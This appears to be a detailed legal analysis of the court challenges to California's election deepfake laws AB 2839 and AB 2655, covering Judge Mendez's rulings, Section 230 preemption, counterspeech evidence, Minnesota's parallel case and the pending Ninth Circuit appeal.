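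Ayers relied mostly on X's Community Notes as evidence that counterspeech works. These notes appear on a post once enough users with different perspectives rate them helpful. He and his colleagues had examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97 percent of them entirely accurate. Renault and colleagues (2024) analysed about 285,000 notes and found that adding a note to a post cut reposts by 49 percent and made the post's author 80 percent more likely to delete it. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans and 36 real posts, Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that trust was about 4.8 percentage points higher for notes with explanations than for plain warning flags.

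None of these studies tested political deepfakes specifically, so Ayers was extrapolating from other misinformation, as he accused Alvarez of doing. A note also cannot help people who saw the post before the note appeared. Musk's post of the Harris parody had no note two days after he shared it.

Ayers also analysed the database that Alvarez had cited. By April 2025 it held 1,188 entries, or 656 separate posts after he removed duplicates and broken links. He found some form of counterspeech on 406 of them, or 61.9 percent. He then checked the other 250 against the two California laws and concluded that the laws did not cover 211 of them. His main finding was that 617 posts, or 94.1 percent, either had counterspeech or fell outside the laws.

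That figure is weak evidence of how well counterspeech works. Ayers counted a post as answered if at least one user had commented that it was fake, or if Grok, X's AI assistant, identified it as fake when he tapped a button. He did not measure how many viewers saw or believed these corrections, and earlier viewers may not have had the Grok button, which was a recent addition. He also did not check how many of the 406 answered posts the laws would have covered, so his data cannot show how often counterspeech reached the kind of deepfake that California wanted to ban.

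Alvarez's own declaration weakened the state's position. According to Ayers, Alvarez acknowledged in it that labelling misinformation generally limits its credibility and spread, and called debunking promising, though he doubted that it could work across a whole state. Mendez cited Ayers's answer that Community Notes and Grok were already working at scale, and held that California had no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail. Mendez did not go through the studies one by one. Because California had the burden of proving that counterspeech would not work, it lost on this point when the evidence on both sides was weak.

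### Parody and its label

California argued that AB 2839 did not cover most parody, because no reasonable person would take a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, or a video of Trump's face on Superman's body, for an authentic record. As in defamation law, the state said, fooling some viewers was not enough to make a video unlawful. A cautious satirist could add the label and be safe in any case. The label would also stay with the video when others shared it, whereas viewers of Musk's post did not see the title of Kohls's post. That is a good argument for putting a disclosure in the video itself.

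The state had trouble applying its theory to Kohls. It had said in its *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that a voter who saw the Harris video could have concluded it was real. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez used this statement to reject the claim that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' work. He also noted that ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones, and that Kohls and The Babylon Bee had used AI to copy politicians' voices. He went further than necessary in suggesting that content only had to appear authentic "in some respect". The law's test was what a reasonable person would believe about the recording, and a realistic voice is not always enough to determine that.

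He was also stricter about labels than in 2024. He applied strict scrutiny to the parody label because it forced artists to add words to creative work, and he said a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to give up the font-size rule if he kept the rest of the label requirement. He refused because, with the general ban gone, a label requirement for parody would burden satirists while leaving fakes made to deceive unlabelled. He now rejected the audio disclosure too, because it belonged to a provision about candidates who portray themselves and so singled out certain speakers, which meant that no part of AB 2839 survived.

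### Vagueness and the final order

Mendez also held that the law was too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to give people fair notice of what they prohibit. He imagined a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's supporters and anger other voters, so its maker could not know whether it was likely to harm the candidate's prospects. California replied that people know whether they have altered a video and whether its content is false. They do, but that does not help them predict the video's effect on an election. At the hearing on 5 August, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody.

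The permanent injunction is narrower than this reasoning. It stops Bonta, Weber and those acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", who are Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2024 order had no such limit. Mendez did not explain the change, but two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. Other satirists can cite his ruling if someone sues them, but it does not bind other judges.

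### A different outcome in Minnesota

Kohls had less success against a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal district court refused him a preliminary injunction in January 2025. It held that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue, because the law did not reach videos he had labelled as parody. His co-plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited too long to claim she needed urgent relief. The Minnesota court therefore did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. The two courts differed on whether a deepfake law covers Kohls's parodies, which has to be settled before the constitutional question.

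## AB 2655 in court: the platform removal duty, Section 230 and the appeal

AB 2655 placed no duty on Kohls himself. He could post what he liked, and X, YouTube or Rumble would have to decide whether to take it down. A platform usually has much less reason than a speaker to defend a particular video. Kohls made the Harris parody and wanted people to see it, but X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year and gains almost nothing from any one of them. (The Harris parody was unusual, since X's owner had shared it himself.)

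### The incentive to remove lawful speech

X Corp., which runs X, and Rumble, a video site, sued to stop the law. Like Terr, they expected it to make platforms remove lawful speech. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) points out that candidates and officials could sue a platform for leaving a video up, but the law gave nobody a claim over a video wrongly taken down.

X Corp. gave examples of posts that would leave a reviewer unsure whether the law applied. In August 2024 the account Kamala HQ posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, saying that Republicans are sometimes rightly accused of being anti-union. The clip stopped just before he added "but not me and not Donald Trump". As with the Romney advertisement, every word was real, so it is unclear whether the law covered the clip. X Corp. also cited an AI-generated picture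 of police forcefully arresting Donald Trump, which a reviewer might or might not consider satire.

Platforms would have to make such decisions quickly and often. X received more than 224 million user reports of all kinds in the first half of 2024. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff check content by hand, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). The brief was filed by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that represents Rumble, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, and Kohls joined it. The group argued that the 36-hour deadline for answering a complaint made the 72-hour deadline for removal irrelevant. That goes too far, because a platform could answer that it had not yet acted, though a candidate who disagreed with that answer could sue immediately.

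The companies also overstated how many people their reviewers would have to know about. Mendez accepted their figure of at least 866 "candidates" in 2026, but X Corp.'s breakdown shows that about 540 were county and city clerks, whom AB 2655 treats as elections officials. That leaves about 330, assuming only two candidates in each race. The companies had a better point about "elected officials", because the legislature did not define the term and it could cover hundreds of thousands of people nationwide. But platforms had to remove fakes of these officials only if the fakes influenced a California election and were likely to undermine confidence in a result.

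The parody exemption, the lack of damages and the requirement of knowledge or recklessness reduce the pressure on platforms. For instance, a platform has a defence if its reviewer honestly mistakes a malicious fake for parody. But it would still have to pay lawyers to make that defence in a fast-tracked case, while deleting the post would cost it almost nothing. This makes the prediction of excessive removal plausible, but the prediction is based on incentives and experience with other takedown rules, not on evidence of how platforms behaved under AB 2655.

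### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. The year before, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened users' posts. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate at all.

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service", such as X, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable, even if the First Amendment protects that material. Together, the two provisions let X choose whether to leave the Harris parody video up or take it down.

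Section 230 also bars liability under any state law that is "inconsistent with this section". This is an express preemption clause, meaning Congress itself specified which state laws the statute overrides. A court can apply it without deciding whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment or whether deepfakes harm elections.

Section 230 does not protect platforms from every claim involving users' posts. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the legal duty comes from the company's role as a publisher. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued Yahoo for failing to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had made of her. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, because "removing content is something publishers do". It let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to remove the profiles, because that duty came from the promise. California would have to show that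 the duty in AB 2655 was more like the duty to keep a promise than the duty in the negligence claim.

### Mendez's ruling on the whole law

Kohls challenged AB 2655 in the same suit as AB 2839. The Babylon Bee and Rickert also argued that the law violated the First Amendment, and X Corp. and Rumble added claims under Section 230. Mendez handled all their cases together. In January 2025, when AB 2655 was due to take effect, the parties agreed to pause its enforcement.

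California's legislators had expected a dispute over Section 230. The bill's first version, from February 2024, contained a clause preserving platforms' rights under the federal law, but a March amendment removed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee later warned that a preemption challenge was likely.

Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025, at the hearing where he also considered AB 2839. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that he granted summary judgment to the challengers and denied California's competing motion. He used a three-part test from *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit case about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook. Under that test, Section 230(c)(1) applies if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the content.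 Only the second part was in dispute.

The duty to remove posts was the easiest part of the law to classify, since the Ninth Circuit had already described removal as publishing. Mendez compared labelling to editing, because a label changes how a post appears. That comparison is less exact, as a label leaves the user's video intact and adds a sentence from the platform. Mendez held that the duty to accept complaints also treated platforms as publishers, because it existed only to support removal and labelling.

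Mendez gave a second reason for striking down the complaint system. Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects a service from liability for giving people "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material. He reasoned that a reporting tool was such a means, and that California could sue a platform whose tool it considered inadequate. This is the weakest part of his ruling, because the provision protects a company for action it has taken, while AB 2655 would penalise a company for failing to build a tool. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Twitter had made child sexual abuse material too hard to report. California could use that decision to argue that a reporting duty can be separate from publishing, though a complaint system would achieve little if platforms had no duty to act on complaints.

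Mendez found that no part of AB 2655 could survive on its own. He also accepted that platforms would "censor too much to avoid liability", which would harm their users and the public.

On 20 August, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), which permanently bars Bonta and Weber from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble. Mendez did not rule on the companies' First Amendment claims because he had decided the case under Section 230.

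Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert still had constitutional claims, and they also post on platforms that were not part of the case. They settled the matter for the time being through an agreement with the state, which Mendez approved on 28 August in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). It bars Bonta and Weber from enforcing AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In return, Mendez left the constitutional claims undecided. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the Section 230 judgment. AB 2655 also allows candidates to sue, and neither order binds them, but a platform they sued could cite Mendez's reasoning.

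### California's case on appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025, in *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. The appeal concerns only AB 2655. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, California did not appeal the ruling against AB 2839, so that decision stands. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that Bonta asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. His opponents filed their briefs on 11 March.

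Cohn joined the case a week later, while still at FIRE, by signing FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). An amicus brief is a filing by someone outside a case who wants to influence its outcome. This one addresses AB 2655 directly, so there is no need to infer his view of that law from his Senate testimony on S. 2770. It also covers Section 230, which that testimony did not need to address.

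In the passages its opponents quote, California mainly argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it gives them "no editorial discretion". A publisher chooses what to carry, but a platform that receives a valid complaint must remove or label the deepfake, whatever the platform thinks. Cohn called this argument "chutzpah" and wrote that California was trying to escape federal law by "regulating away the very activity that law protects". If the state were right, any legislature could avoid Section 230 by making removal compulsory. X Corp. added that platforms would need to use judgment to decide which posts the law covered.

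California also argued that AB 2655 does not make platforms monitor their users, since they need to act only after a complaint. The challengers replied that Section 230 protects decisions about removal whether or not a platform has to search for the content. They also pointed out that platforms must find and remove copies of anything already taken down, which does require some searching. The first reply matters more, because Yahoo too had received complaints before Barnes sued.

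The state's third argument was that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. X Corp. answered that every law creates a duty to obey it, so by that reasoning Section 230 would never apply to a statute. The Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to claims under California's unfair competition law and federal laws on child sexual abuse material.

California's comparison with bookstores is stronger. A state can punish a bookseller who knowingly sells child sexual abuse material, and California saw no sign that Congress meant to exempt online companies from similar rules. Traditional libel law held publishers responsible for what they printed, but generally held distributors such as bookstores responsible only if they knew or had reason to know what they were selling. AB 2655's knowledge requirement resembles the rule for distributors.

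Cohn replied that the First Amendment does not protect such material but generally does protect political deepfakes. More importantly, he wrote, Section 230 overrides state laws even where the content is illegal. He cited *Backpage v. McKenna* (2012), in which a federal court in Washington blocked a state criminal law aimed at online services that carried sex advertisements involving children. Congress later added an exception for certain state sex-trafficking prosecutions, which it would not have needed if states already had that power. He also relied on *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which another federal appeals court held that "publisher" in Section 230 includes distributors. The Supreme Court has never decided whether *Zeran* was right, so California's argument may have a better chance there than in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents weigh against it.

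### The undecided First Amendment claim

The Ninth Circuit could also uphold Mendez's judgment on First Amendment grounds. Rumble and the content creators asked it to, and X Corp. supported them without arguing the point in detail. They noted that California had conceded in the lower court that AB 2655 is content-based and subject to strict scrutiny.

Much of their argument repeats the case against AB 2839, but platforms have a further claim based on their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court recognised that selecting and presenting other people's speech can be protected expression. Rumble has rules against pornography, racist material and incitement to violence, but it does not label users' posts because it does not want to express a view about them. AB 2655 would make Rumble publish the state's label and write an accompanying explanation. This argument applies to labels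 on malicious fakes as well as on satire.

The challengers also argued that the law covered too little. It exempted platforms with fewer than a million California users, such as Truth Social and Parler, although a legislative committee had acknowledged that smaller platforms might cause most of the concern. It also did not cover AI-made "Swifties for Trump" pictures, which suggested that Taylor Swift's fans supported him, if they did not show a candidate or official. An exemption for the platforms that may be the worst source of the problem is hard to defend, although it is not always a fault to limit a law to its most harmful targets.

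Cohn's brief repeats several arguments from his Senate testimony, including the lack of evidence that deepfakes change elections. By 2026 he could also cite reviews of the 2024 elections, including a Knight First Amendment Institute study of 78 election deepfakes. The brief has a new example of a true message that a deepfake law might ban. In March 2026 Senate Republicans released an attack ad in which a deepfake of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, spoke words Talarico had written. FIRE and TechFreedom argued that AB 2655 would require a platform to remove a similar video of a California candidate because the candidate had written the words but never spoken them. A court could avoid that result by deciding that a candidate "says" what he writes, but a platform facing a deadline might remove the video anyway.

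Other examples in the brief show that the removal duty could cover content that has little to do with politics. If a candidate's neighbour posted a doctored video of the candidate during a dispute over a property line, the duty could apply as long as the video was likely to harm the candidate's reputation. Cohn also objected to the 120-day period, citing *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), which struck down an Ohio law on false campaign statements. He attributed that decision to the Supreme Court, but it came from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, so it carries less weight than he implied.

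Cohn took a harder line on one point than he had in 2023, when he told Ossoff that he thought the government could "in principle" regulate realistic deepfakes made to mislead voters. In the brief, written as counsel for two advocacy groups, he called it questionable whether the state had even a legitimate interest in protecting the public from false campaign speech, including deepfakes. He also argued that AB 2655 would fail even if the interest were compelling. Mendez had accepted such an interest in the AB 2839 case.

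Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X Corp., counted eleven amicus briefs on the challengers' side. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, focused on Section 230. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) argued that deepfakes belong to a tradition of exaggerated political speech that dates back to the country's founders. Washington Legal Foundation's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The Liberty Justice Center (2026) argued that counterspeech remains an effective remedy. The challengers could also cite another case brought by The Babylon Bee, in which a federal court blocked a similar Hawaii law in January 2026.

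No decision in the California appeal had been reported by early December 2026. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it does not have to decide the First Amendment question. If it vacates his judgment, the state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 against other platforms will end, and the courts will have to address the constitutional claims he set aside.
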